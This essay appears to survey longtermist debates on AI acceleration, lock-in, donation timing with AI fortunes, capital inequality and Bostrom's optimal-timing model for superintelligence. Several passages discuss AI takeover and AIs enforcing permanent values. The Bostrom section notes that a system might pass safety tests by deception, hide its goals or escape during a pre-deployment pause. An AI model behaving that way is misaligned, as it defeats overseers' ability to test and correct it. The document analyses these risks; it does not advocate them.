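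METR has also examined how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work is probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to a note in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

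Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that he is now much more confident that AI will soon do all the work of AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow. For that to happen, each improvement in AI has to produce enough extra research to bring the next one sooner. A company with a million AI researchers might still have too few chips to run their experiments. Even without further acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two or three times faster, and he thinks that is already more than we can handle.

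### How the effects of a decision could last

Fast progress makes the present influential over the far future only if the effects of today's decisions last. A common objection is that later events will cancel these effects. Many people who accept this make an exception for extinction, because it is permanent. They conclude that we should concentrate on helping humanity survive and leave the quality of its future to later people.

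In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill first questions the exception. If humans die out but most other mammals survive, he thinks it more likely than not that another species will eventually build a civilisation on Earth. If none does, he thinks there is about an even chance that aliens will settle our part of the universe. Treating both chances as 50% leaves a 25% chance that nobody replaces us. If the replacements would do as well as we would, preventing extinction is worth 75% less than it seems.

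We can restore the full value only by judging that the replacements would be worse. Saying that an AI takeover would be bad in the long run requires a similar judgement, since the AI would probably build its own civilisation. MacAskill sees no good reason to make such comparisons but refuse to ask whether a future dominated by the United States would be better or worse than one dominated by China.

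He then responds to the claim that the effects of everything else fade over time. He grants that history has been unstable so far, but compares it to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. Past rulers died, and they could not choose what the next generation would believe or make institutions follow their wishes after their deaths. Advanced AI might remove all these limits.

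A government that dominated the world and wanted its constitution to last forever could train an AI to enforce it and make every police and military robot obey that AI. The government could store copies of the AI in many places so that no accident could destroy them all. As the AIs in charge learned and changed, it could reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way, without a world government.

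Very long lives could also preserve values. If Stalin had uploaded his mind, or trained an AI to imitate him closely, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. Medicine that stopped ageing would let human rulers stay in power too. People might also learn to edit their own minds, so that a believer could prevent any evidence from changing his faith.

Even rulers who died could design their successors. Most future minds may be AIs whose values are chosen by their makers, and a dictator could rule without prisons if his subjects were designed to love him. Values could also become entrenched in a democracy. If moral progress depends on children rejecting some of their parents' beliefs, parents who can choose their children's values may end that progress without meaning to.

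The kinds of events that overthrew rulers in the past may become rarer. Few new inventions can surprise a civilisation that has made nearly every possible discovery, and a world government has no foreign rivals.

The division of space could last even if many powers remained. MacAskill thinks star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first owners could keep them indefinitely. If those who reach a star first are allowed to keep it, the groups that are strongest when settlement begins will own almost everything from then on. Auctioning the stars would favour whoever was richest at the time. Probes might leave soon after an intelligence explosion because, as Armstrong and Sandberg calculated, launching them takes little energy compared with the sun's output.

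A government could start on this path before any of the technology existed. Suppose its leaders can keep power for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and use those 20 to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Because each period is twice as long as the one before, 17 periods cover more than a million years. Leaders with a 90% chance of getting through each period have a 17% chance of lasting that long. If the chance per period is 99%, that rises to 84%.

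MacAskill expects events this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty, measured as variance, over how good the future will be. He thinks most of that third will come from causes other than extinction or AI takeover.

These chances hold only if the regime's yearly risk of collapse halves from one period to the next. If that risk stayed at 0.1%, the regime would almost certainly fall within 10,000 years, as in Tarsney's calculation. Storing copies of an AI protects it against fires and bombs, but every copy has the same flaws.

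It is also hard to predict whether a lasting effect will be good, even for someone who correctly predicts that it will last. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may have shaped the far future, if the United States builds superintelligence first and AI enforces institutions based on their liberal ideas. The founders could not have foreseen this, and their constitution also protected slavery. An AI built in 1787 to enforce that constitution perfectly would have preserved slavery too.

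### Survival or a better future

*Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025) introduces the essay series *Better Futures*. Its main claim is that even if humanity survives, the future will probably be only a small fraction as good as it could have been. Improving that future may therefore matter more than making survival more likely.

An example in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) shows how much more improving the future could matter than ensuring survival. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and, if it survives, can expect 10% of the value of the best future it could realistically achieve. The expected value of its future is then 0.8 × 10%, or 8% of the best. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Keeping the same chance of survival but guaranteeing the best future if humanity survives would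 raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 10%.

| Share of possible value if we survive | Gain from perfect safety | Gain from a perfect future | Second gain ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 50% | 10 points | 40 points | 4 |
| 80% | 16 points | 16 points | 1 |
| 95% | 19 points | 4 points | 0.2 |

Nobody can achieve perfect safety or a perfect future, so a donor can't use the factor of 36 to predict what her next dollar will do. But it does show how small an improvement in the future's quality would be enough to compete with reducing the risk of extinction. In the example, halving that risk adds 1 point, and so does raising the quality of the future from 10% to 11.25%. If we don't know how to achieve even that increase in quality, but do know how to make a pandemic less likely, survival may still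 be the better cause.

MacAskill and Moorhouse base these percentages on which gambles are worth taking. If the future we can expect is worth 10% of the best future, we should prefer a gamble with an 11% chance of the best future and an 89% chance of extinction soon to having the expected future for certain. Many readers will take their reluctance to accept that gamble as evidence that 10% is too low.

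MacAskill and Moorhouse try to explain why a pleasant future could still score so badly. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people are alive at any time, free to live as they like, with war over and nature restored. This society might own vast numbers of digital minds and treat them as software. It might ban something that would have made life much better, or fill space with blissful minds that have no friends or knowledge. If knowledge and friendship matter in themselves, filling space with such minds could waste nearly all the value the future might have had. People often fail to notice moral mistakes on this scale, as the history of slavery shows.

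The flaws do more damage if the value of a future is the product of several factors. A civilisation that scores 60% on each of five factors then achieves only 8% of the possible value. If the factors add up, it achieves 60%, and the case for improving the future over making it safer is much weaker.

### Which moral views support the claim

On the total view, a galaxy full of people as happy as those in a common-sense utopia could be billions of times better than that utopia. A humanity that stayed small would therefore achieve far less than 10% of the possible value, and the ratio would be far higher than 36.

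If value has an upper limit, a world with a hundred billion happy people at a time may come close to it. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi admit that common sense favours such a limit. They would not trade common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If the limit is low enough for that utopia to be worth 95% of the best future, guaranteeing survival adds almost five times as much value as making the future perfect.

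However, an upper limit doesn't guarantee that most futures are good. The limit may be very high, or it may apply to happiness but not to suffering, so that a large civilisation with a few terrible lives in every city does badly. On some other views, only wellbeing above a certain positive level counts in a population's favour, so a vast population of barely happy people might be worse than nobody at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that most plausible moral views are hard to satisfy.

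Someone unsure which view is right could average them. If she gives equal probability to a 10% future and a 95% future, she expects 52.5%, and the ratio falls from 36 to less than 4. Averaging assumes that the best future matters equally on both views, which is controversial.

The example doesn't fit a strict person-affecting view, on which the missing generations are no loss. On the asymmetry, the moral priority is preventing misery, so the quality of the future matters much more than its existence.

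### Beyond existential risk

Bostrom's Maxipok rule of thumb is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi object with an example in which terrorists have a 1% chance of killing everyone with an engineered disease. A strong world government would reduce that chance to zero, but it would be somewhat authoritarian and would permanently make the future 5% less valuable. The government would lower the future's expected value from 99% to 95% of what is possible, yet it would still be the right choice under Maxipok because it removes the risk of extinction.

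They split the effect of any act into two parts:

total effect = (change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe × value of the future without the act) + (chance of avoiding catastrophe with the act × change in the value of the future)

For the world government, this is (0.01 × 1) + (1 × –0.05), or –0.04. Maxipok considers only the first part.

Ignoring the second part would do little harm if nearly every possible future were either almost worthless or almost ideal. Bostrom suggested that many civilisations that are good enough would gradually approach the best path. One argument for this is that people eventually run out of selfish things to buy. Someone who owned a galaxy could do little more for her own comfort, so even a weak desire to do good might determine how she used most of it.

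MacAskill and Assadi reply that she may have the wrong idea of what is good and build endless temples to her favourite god. Selfish wants can also grow without limit, for instance if many people each want to be the richest. A dictator who suspects that moral argument would change his mind can refuse to listen to it.

Bostrom's defenders can answer that the worst lock-ins already count as existential catastrophes, since the term covers any permanent and drastic loss of potential. Someone following Maxipok would therefore try to prevent a dictatorship that would destroy 95% of the future's value. The dispute is mainly about smaller losses, like the 5% in the example. People who take "existential risk" to mean only the risk of extinction will overlook the dictatorship.

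Some of MacAskill and Assadi's proposals don't require us to know which values are best. Governments could write treaties on digital minds and space that expire unless people later renew them, or temporarily ban claims to other star systems. If we can't predict which lock-in would be good, we have a reason to keep the choice open. But a rule against permanent decisions may itself need a strong enforcer.

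### If AI comes soon, can anyone use the time?

People have more influence in a critical decade only if they can do something useful before it ends. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Leverage here means how much good an effort would do if a scenario came true, regardless of how likely that scenario is.

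If advanced AI arrives early, the case for acting at once is stronger because the risk of an AI takeover is higher and fewer people are working to prevent it. With more time, researchers could learn more, safety groups could grow, and institutions could get used to AI. Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is better.

Two researchers separately estimated how good that future would be in each scenario. They multiplied the chances that the world would avoid an extreme concentration of power, avoid other disasters, put people with good enough values in charge, and let those values develop well. One researcher got 21% of the best future for 2027 and 27% for 2035, and the other got 4.4% and 6.8%. By these estimates, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as reducing it by 1.3 or 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

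Both rated 2045 below 2035, mainly because they think China would be more likely to lead by then. They put the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China dominates and between 7% and 22% if the United States does. A reader who doubts that difference has little reason to prefer 2035 to 2045.

The note concludes that experienced researchers who can start immediately probably have the most leverage over takeover risk if AI comes soon, because they may be able to reduce it by more than the extra half point. It tentatively favours dates more than ten years away for improving the future once a takeover has been avoided. The note's two researchers have little confidence in the numbers and say they might have reached a different ranking on another day. Their estimates for the same year differ by a factor of three to five, while each researcher's own estimates vary by at most a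 factor of two between scenarios.

If we use their 2035 figures instead of 10% in the *Better Futures* example, a perfect future adds about 11 or 55 times as much as perfect safety. The claim holds with either figure, but the exact factor of 36 doesn't mean much.

### What remains of the base-rate argument

In 2020, MacAskill started from a tiny probability that people alive now are among the most influential ever, and asked for extraordinary evidence to raise it. He now gives that starting point less weight because the other way of reasoning has predicted events better, but nothing he said in the 2025 interview shows that the starting point was mistaken.

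The record he relies on gives his argument only limited support. Pandemics had happened before 2020, and solar panels had been getting cheaper for decades, so correctly predicting such things is weak support for a claim with a prior probability of one in 100 million. METR's figures are similarly limited, because we could see the same rapid progress in a world where AI becomes an ordinary technology and the decisive century is the twenty-fourth. To meet MacAskill's original demand for evidence, this progress would have to be millions of times less likely in such a world than in one where our century is decisive, and it plainly isn't.

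A donor needs much weaker evidence, since she only has to compare this century with the others her money could reach. In Trammell's example of ten centuries, a Bayes factor of 9 was enough. AI that is close to automating its own development could plausibly be evidence that strong. The growth of investment is also a reason to separate this period from later ones, because that growth can't be repeated.

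Defending the bolder claim requires an answer to the starting point itself. Ord offered one in 2019, when he argued that a permanent lock-in can happen only once and is therefore more likely to come early. MacAskill's later account of how AI could enforce a constitution or fix the ownership of the stars makes such a lock-in more plausible, which strengthens the objection he resisted in 2019.

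## 2026: whether to invest AI fortunes or give them away now

A donor who accepts that the next ten years may be critical still has to decide when in those years to spend. In 2026 this became a practical question for thousands of people who worked for AI companies or had invested in them. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. She estimated that these assets could support at least $37 billion in giving a year, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

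Anthropic has a charitable fund and also matches shares that its employees pledge to charity, adding up to three for each one. Canelakes estimates that the fund, the employees' pledges and the match were worth about $144 billion on 23 November, $12 billion less than four days earlier because the share price had fallen. This excludes the founders' pledges. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to keep most of theirs until November 2027. Until then, their charitable money stays invested in AI whether or not they think it should.

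They may also be slow to give once they can. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger, who runs the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, finds it plausible that AI donors will spend 10% of their charitable assets a year, or $40 billion from $400 billion. The political theorist Rob Reich replies that even wealthy people have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% a year, or $4–6 billion. He is especially worried about donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that give donors their whole tax deduction at once but set no deadline for grants. Berger thinks these accounts pay out about 20% a year on average. Reich answers that, despite this average, some people leave the money there for life.

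### MacAskill and Davidson's case for saving

Some donors may be delaying their giving deliberately. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a conversation from July 2026, MacAskill and Davidson argue that donors who expect AI to transform the economy should also expect extraordinary investment returns. They think a fund could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold, and that market prices don't yet reflect this. They suggest that donors spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion rather than before it.

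A tenfold gain over five years would require a very high return of 58% a year, and a hundredfold gain would require 151%. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it went public, so a hundredfold rise would take it to about $150 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year. An early investor in a small company could achieve such a gain more easily than someone buying Anthropic shares today.

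High returns would be no use if the money arrived too late, but MacAskill and Davidson argue that donors shouldn't treat the arrival of AI as capable as people as a hard deadline for spending. Important decisions may still lie ahead, and money may be easier to use well. A charity that receives $100 million today has to find good staff, train them and learn to manage them. If AI could do all their work, the charity could buy more computing instead. MacAskill and Davidson would use such AI researchers to protect against engineered diseases, secure computer systems, study how AI models work inside, and explore neglected subjects that need little equipment, such as population ethics. They expect prices to change so quickly that donors who adapt faster than large institutions will find "crazy philanthropic bargains".

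MacAskill himself worries that large-scale giving may require a series of real-world lessons, each depending on the one before. If a donor has to open a clinic and watch it for a year before she knows how to design the next one, a million AI researchers can't shorten that year.

A donor might also change her mind about giving while her fund grows. One proposed remedy is to give the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. The Anthropic founders are not bound in this way, since they can revoke their pledges.

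MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. A small donor can put all her money into the best projects available now, while someone with $10 billion soon runs out of them.

All of this comes from an informal conversation about unfinished research. At the end of November 2026, Forethought's page on William MacAskill still listed no written version.

### Manifund's reply

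Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, had seen a draft and replied in August with *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. The reply reports MacAskill's estimate that a large donor might want to spend 5% of her current charitable budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the figure should be 30–50%.

Anthropic's fund was worth $74 billion on 23 November. Five percent of that is $3.7 billion, while Manifund's range of 30–50% is $22–37 billion, or about $7–12 billion a year from 2027 to 2029. Berger's comparison of $40 billion a year to five Gates Foundations implies about $8 billion a year for each, so to meet Manifund's range, this fund alone would have to give about as much as the Gates Foundation does.

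Manifund accepts that AI shares may rise tenfold. One reader of Manifund's piece, who also invests in AI, objects to treating such gains as certain, because many more people would buy the shares if the gains were obvious. But Manifund's main objection holds even if MacAskill is right about returns, because most people who will give alongside this donor also own AI shares.

Suppose a donor has $1 billion. If she gives it this year, when others give $1 billion to the same causes, she provides half of the total. If she waits until her money has grown to $10 billion, the other donors' investments will also have grown tenfold, and they will be giving $1 trillion a year instead of the $100 billion they could have given at today's investment values. She would then provide about 1% of the total. Her share falls because so many new donors have arrived, and the high return doesn't help, since her share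 would be about 1% even if nobody's investments had grown.

Whether a smaller share of a larger total does less good depends on how quickly the best opportunities run out. The table shows how much her gift adds to what the other donors achieve, under three assumptions. In the last column, AI has also made the work these donors pay for 100 times cheaper. The numbers are comparable only within a row.

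| How the good done rises with the work paid for | Give $1 billion now | Wait and give $10 billion | Wait, with work 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| With the square root | 0.41 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| By the same amount for each doubling | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If twice as much work always does twice as much good, she should wait. If the good rises with the square root of the work, she should give now unless AI makes the work much cheaper. In the last row, cheap AI workers make no difference, because they help every donor equally and her share of the work stays at 1%. MacAskill and Davidson's argument would then hold only if she spotted the bargains before other donors did.

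Manifund's example may overstate how much money is coming. Its $100 billion a year is more than twice Ransohoff's estimate, and many new donors will prefer other causes. If a tenth of the money went to this donor's causes, her share after waiting would be about 9%. Waiting would then do slightly more good than giving now on the square-root assumption (0.49 against 0.41), but on the doubling assumption giving now would still do about seven times as much good as waiting.

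Jeff Kaufman, who is building an early-warning system for engineered pandemics, had made a similar argument in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025). He imagines that he has $200,000 to give, and that other people will give his favourite charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. If he has already decided to give half of his money this year, giving the other $100,000 now would raise this year's total by 9%, while giving it next year would raise that year's total by only 1%. On the doubling assumption, the $100,000 would have to grow about ninefold in a year to do as much good later.

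Kaufman acknowledges that Anthropic could fail or that its employees might want to fund other things, but he has acted on the argument. In *Donating 80% while it still counts*, published in May 2026, he reports that he and his wife gave away 81% of their income in 2025, up from the half they had given since 2014. He doesn't think they are risking much, because their savings would improve their own lives only if the world stayed fairly normal, and he thinks the chance of that is getting small. Their net worth still rose by 18% after inflation, because their retirement savings were in shares.

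### Time to grow, and time to act

Kaufman and Manifund stress that organisations need time to grow. A charity that starts with 10 people in 2026 and doubles its staff every year has 80 by 2029. If its donor waits until 2029 to found it, it has 10 that year, however much she gives. Donors also learn from early grants what works. AI that replaced the whole staff would remove part of the advantage of starting early, but Manifund points out that a new organisation would still need to win other people's trust.

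The two sides are closer than their figures of 5% and 30–50% suggest. MacAskill thinks some of the best gifts are those made now to help donors give more, and more effectively, during the critical period. Manifund replies that ordinary grants to young charities already do this. They disagree about how much money such work can absorb. MacAskill estimates that good opportunities today amount to perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund points to American elections, where it says spending will reach $20 billion in 2026 alone, and argues that having wise leaders in office during an intelligence explosion would be extremely valuable. It also suggests giving $100 million to its own grant programme, so it has an interest in the answer.

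Manifund also worries that by the time AI can replace people, people may have lost their influence over what happens. MacAskill had suggested that donors might eventually let an AI with the right goals run a foundation. Manifund objects that waiting for such systems and then giving them hundreds of billions of dollars to make AI safe sounds like letting AI take over. It would rather use today's less capable AI while people can still correct it.

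Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in a reply beneath the forum version of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. He expects that by the time a patient donor spends her money, she will be dead, or humanity will already have lost, or things will be going well and funding will be abundant. He adds that investing in AI may speed up the technology she is worried about. Buying existing shares on the stock market mostly changes who owns them, so any one such purchase probably has little effect, but buying new shares gives the company money to spend.

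A high chance of catastrophe doesn't by itself settle whether to give now or invest. If a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that it will be too late when she spends, a tenfold return still multiplies her money by five in expectation. But spending the money earlier might have reduced that 50% chance, which a larger fund can't do afterwards.

A commenter on the same page traces part of the dispute to what each side hopes to achieve. MacAskill thinks improving humanity's future may matter more than making humanity more likely to survive. Someone who agrees has more reason to save, because it may be clearer how to influence the future once an intelligence explosion has begun. But if the institutions that will shape the future take years to build, she has to start funding them before then.

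### Ramsey's rule when growth is very fast

The Ramsey rule can show whether it is worth saving to make later people richer. Under the rule, extra consumption is worth less to people who already consume more, and how much less depends on η.

Suppose AI makes consumption per person grow by 30% a year. After 20 years, people consume about 190 times as much as they do now. Even without any pure time preference, an extra unit of consumption is then worth 1/190 as much as it is today if η = 1, and about 1/36,000 as much if η = 2. For a gift to those later consumers to be worth the wait, the fund must grow by at least 30% a year in the first case and 69% in the second. (The usual shortcut, ηg, gives 60% in the second case, but it is accurate only when growth is slow.)

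So even a hundredfold return would be too small if it took 20 years.

If it took only five years, consumption would have risen less than fourfold, and the later gift would do 27 times as much good with η = 1, or seven times as much with η = 2. A donor who wants to enrich people can therefore do more good by waiting while her fund grows much faster than the economy. That can't continue for long, because her fund would eventually own most of the economy.

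Reich reaches a similar conclusion without the formula. He says that if AI brings abundance in 10 or 20 years, fewer causes will need charitable money, so donors who believe the forecasts should spend more now. He recommends that donors who are unsure where to give send a substantial share to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, or to GiveWell's recommended charities, instead of leaving the money in a donor-advised fund.

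This argument assumes that growth reaches the people the donor wants to help. If the average person becomes 190 times richer while a farmer in Malawi gains nothing, an extra dollar will be worth as much to him in 2046 as today. A patient donor could help him with a much larger sum, but he would have spent 20 years in poverty that she could have relieved.

Saving for influence is different because the ability to affect a decision doesn't lose value as consumers grow richer. Suppose governments meet in 2046 to decide who may settle other star systems, and a donor wants to pay for research and public debate beforehand. If her fund has grown as fast as the world's wealth, she can pay for as large a share of that work as she could have in 2026, even though everyone else is 190 times richer. She does more good by waiting if the decisions of 2046 matter more than today's, or if she understands them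 better by then. If other donors' funds have grown faster than hers, Manifund's objection applies again.

### Who owns the machines

How much influence a fund keeps also depends on who owns everything else. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, starts from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Extra hammers are of little use without extra workers to use them, so when owners accumulate capital, workers become relatively scarce, wages rise and returns fall.

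If robots can use the tools that workers use now, owners can keep adding machines without needing more workers. The share of income that goes to capital, historically between 20% and 40% in rich countries, would then rise towards 100%, and people who own little would earn almost nothing from work. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If nearly all income came from capital, income inequality would move towards the figures for wealth and shares. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

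Ordinary savings may not protect people, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, usually their own homes. A modest house in Kansas City contributes nothing to making robots or computer chips. And many fast-growing companies are private, so only founders, early employees and large investors can own shares in them.

Small differences in saving then lead to enormous differences in wealth. Suppose two families each own $1 million and earn 10% a year. One saves 90% of its income, so its wealth grows by 9% a year, while the other saves half and grows by 5%. After 100 years, the first family is 42 times as rich as the second. Ramsey made a similar prediction in 1928, that if some people were more patient than others, society would divide into a thrifty class with everything it wanted and an improvident class living at subsistence level.

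Poor countries might lose their main way of catching up with rich ones. On average, they have grown faster than rich countries for about 75 years by importing machines and methods that make their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect that if workers no longer matter much to production, each country's income per person will stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with, unless it has valuable natural resources. In that case, the farmer in Malawi may not get richer through economic growth.

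On this account, a patient charitable fund could become one of the world's largest owners of wealth. A foundation that spends 1% of its income and has no heirs would outgrow the fortune of any family that earned the same return and spent 20%. For a donor who wants influence in a century, this is the best argument for waiting. But such a fund would also give a few trustees extraordinary power over everyone else. Reich calls large-scale philanthropy an exercise of power that deserves scrutiny as well as gratitude, and a foundation this large would deserve far more scrutiny.

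Trammell and Patel argue that a worldwide, highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality becoming extreme, unless the rich become unusually generous. If the tax covered charitable funds, they would grow more slowly too. The economist Brian Albrecht disputes both the tax and the prediction that workers' share of income will fall to zero. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he tries to separate questions that he thinks the debate has mixed together, such as how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax on capital. If machines wear out quickly, for example, owners have to spend much of their income on replacing them, and their fortunes grow more slowly than the gross return suggests.

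In *Dos Capital*, also a reply to the essay, Mowshowitz complains that economic arguments about AI often depend on unstated assumptions. A forecast that today's shareholders will own the future assumes that whoever holds power later will respect their shares. Trammell and Patel consider a world that AI has made more stable, where people have more control than they do now over what they leave to their descendants. But property has always depended on courts and police, and an owner whose robots obey someone else can't enforce a claim against that person. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes, or an AI that nobody controlled, could take people's savings with little to fear from them.

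If a donor's shares would grow a hundredfold but she thinks there is only a one in ten chance that anyone will honour them, her expected return is still tenfold. But her fund would survive mainly in futures where courts still work and power is divided, and would be lost if a dictator or an AI took over. If she wants to make a takeover less likely, she has to spend the money before it happens.

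## 2024–2026: when superintelligence should be built, and for whom

Companies and governments also have to choose when to build superintelligence, if they build it at all. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom put safety far ahead of speed for anyone who holds the total view. But in the last part of the paper, he says speed matters much more for someone who counts only people who already exist.

Bostrom explained that humanity's survival to settle the stars isn't enough for someone alive today, because everyone she cares about may have died of old age by then. He thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of a life-extending breakthrough within their lifetimes below about 1%. Even a 1% chance of living for billions of years could be worth an enormous amount to her, provided that extra years and resources keep making her life better. He wasn't sure they would, because Bill Gates didn't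 seem vastly happier than people with far less money, though future technology might offer better uses for wealth, such as expanding people's minds.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

Twenty-three years later, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) quantified this choice. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous heart operation rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison some writers make. The patient may die in surgery, but her disease will kill her without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

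He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone's yearly risk of death might stay at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07%. Their remaining life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability x, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97.1%. Even at a 90% risk, people could expect 140 more years of life on average, over three times what they can expect now.

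The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest risk worth taking would be 33%, or 67% if it also made life twice as good. The comparison is also only between launching today and never launching. If safety research is making progress, it may be better to wait.

### How long to wait

In the next version of the model, 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, which gives the average person 40 years. Meanwhile, safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

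(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. It is about 0.105 if research removes a tenth of the risk each year.

With these figures, the risk at launch should be about 19%. Another year of research would then lower the risk by about 2 percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during that year, and each of them would have had an 81% chance of a very long life. The harm from waiting would therefore about equal the benefit. If the risk starts at 50%, it takes 9.4 years to fall to 19%.

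Very slow safety progress favours launching early because waiting achieves little. If research removes 0.1% of the risk each year, a year's delay lowers it from 50% to 49.95%, while 2.5% of people die. Very fast progress also favours an early launch, because there is soon little risk left to remove. If research removes 90% of the risk each year, the risk falls from 50% to 5% in one year and to about 1% in less than two. Rates in between justify the longest waits, but with a starting risk of 50%, no rate justifies waiting more than about ten years.

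The table gives the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for that starting risk, with and without pure time preference.

| Share of the risk removed each year | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3% rate, and life twice as good after success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Never launch | Launch at once |
| 0.1% | Launch at once | 142 years | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | 29 years | Launch at once |
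| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the delay because most of the benefit lies centuries away. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today and 40 expected years are worth 18, so success is worth less than twice as much as ordinary life instead of 35 times as much. Pure time preference usually counts against later generations, but here it would give them some protection, because people who care less about their own distant future have less reason to risk everyone's future.

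If successfully building superintelligence would make life much better, discounting the future becomes a reason to hurry, because impatient people want that better life sooner.

Lower starting risks justify shorter waits. If the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year, the best delay is eight months without discounting and 2.6 years with a 3% discount rate. With that discount rate and a doubled quality of life, it is best to launch immediately.

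Most people are more cautious than these averages imply. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. When Bostrom allows for this by valuing extra years somewhat less for people who already expect many, the 6.7-year delay in the table rises to 8.4 years.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research will probably progress unevenly. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once the finished system exists, because researchers could then test it directly and use it to help with their work. He supposes that progress would be very rapid for some weeks or months and fast for about another year, then slow as the easier problems ran out.

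On these assumptions, the best time to pause is after developers have built the system but before they deploy it widely. The pause often lasts months or a few years. In some of his scenarios, it is even worth speeding up the earlier work to reach this stage sooner. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

A fixed pause is also worse than one whose length depends on test results. Developers should launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Adjusting the pause this way only helps if they are prepared to act on a bad result and a dangerous system can't pass the tests by deception. If the system can hide its goals or escape while researchers study it, the pause comes at the most dangerous moment.

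Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and that it leaves out the impersonal perspective, which includes everyone who might live later. He had planned to cover that perspective but set it aside because the paper was already long, and he says he may never return to it.

### When later generations count

Leaving out later generations changes the answer a great deal. Bostrom mentions a 2021 model by Binder that has a similar structure but takes the impersonal perspective. In Binder's model, the downside of waiting is the risk that something other than AI destroys humanity first. Deaths from old age don't count as a reason to hurry, because other people will replace those who die.

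Suppose other causes have a 0.1% chance each year of destroying humanity. If the risk from AI starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, someone who wants humanity to last would wait about 38 years, when the risk is below 1%. Someone who counts only existing people would launch after 9.4 years, at a 19% risk. If research removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year, she would launch at once, while someone who wants humanity to last would wait about 170 years.

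The difference arises because people die at a rate of 2.5% a year, while humanity as a whole faces a much smaller yearly risk of extinction. A 38-year delay would be very bad for existing people, since about 60% of them would die before the launch.

Even a little concern for later generations can justify a much longer wait. In the same example, launching after 9.4 years gives existing people an average of about 910 more years of life. If they were willing to give up a tenth of those years for later generations, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk would fall from 19% to 6%.

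Other economic models are about how much danger a society should accept to grow richer. In Bostrom's summary of a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, a utilitarian planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The decision depends heavily on η in the Ramsey rule, the rate at which extra consumption loses value as people grow richer.

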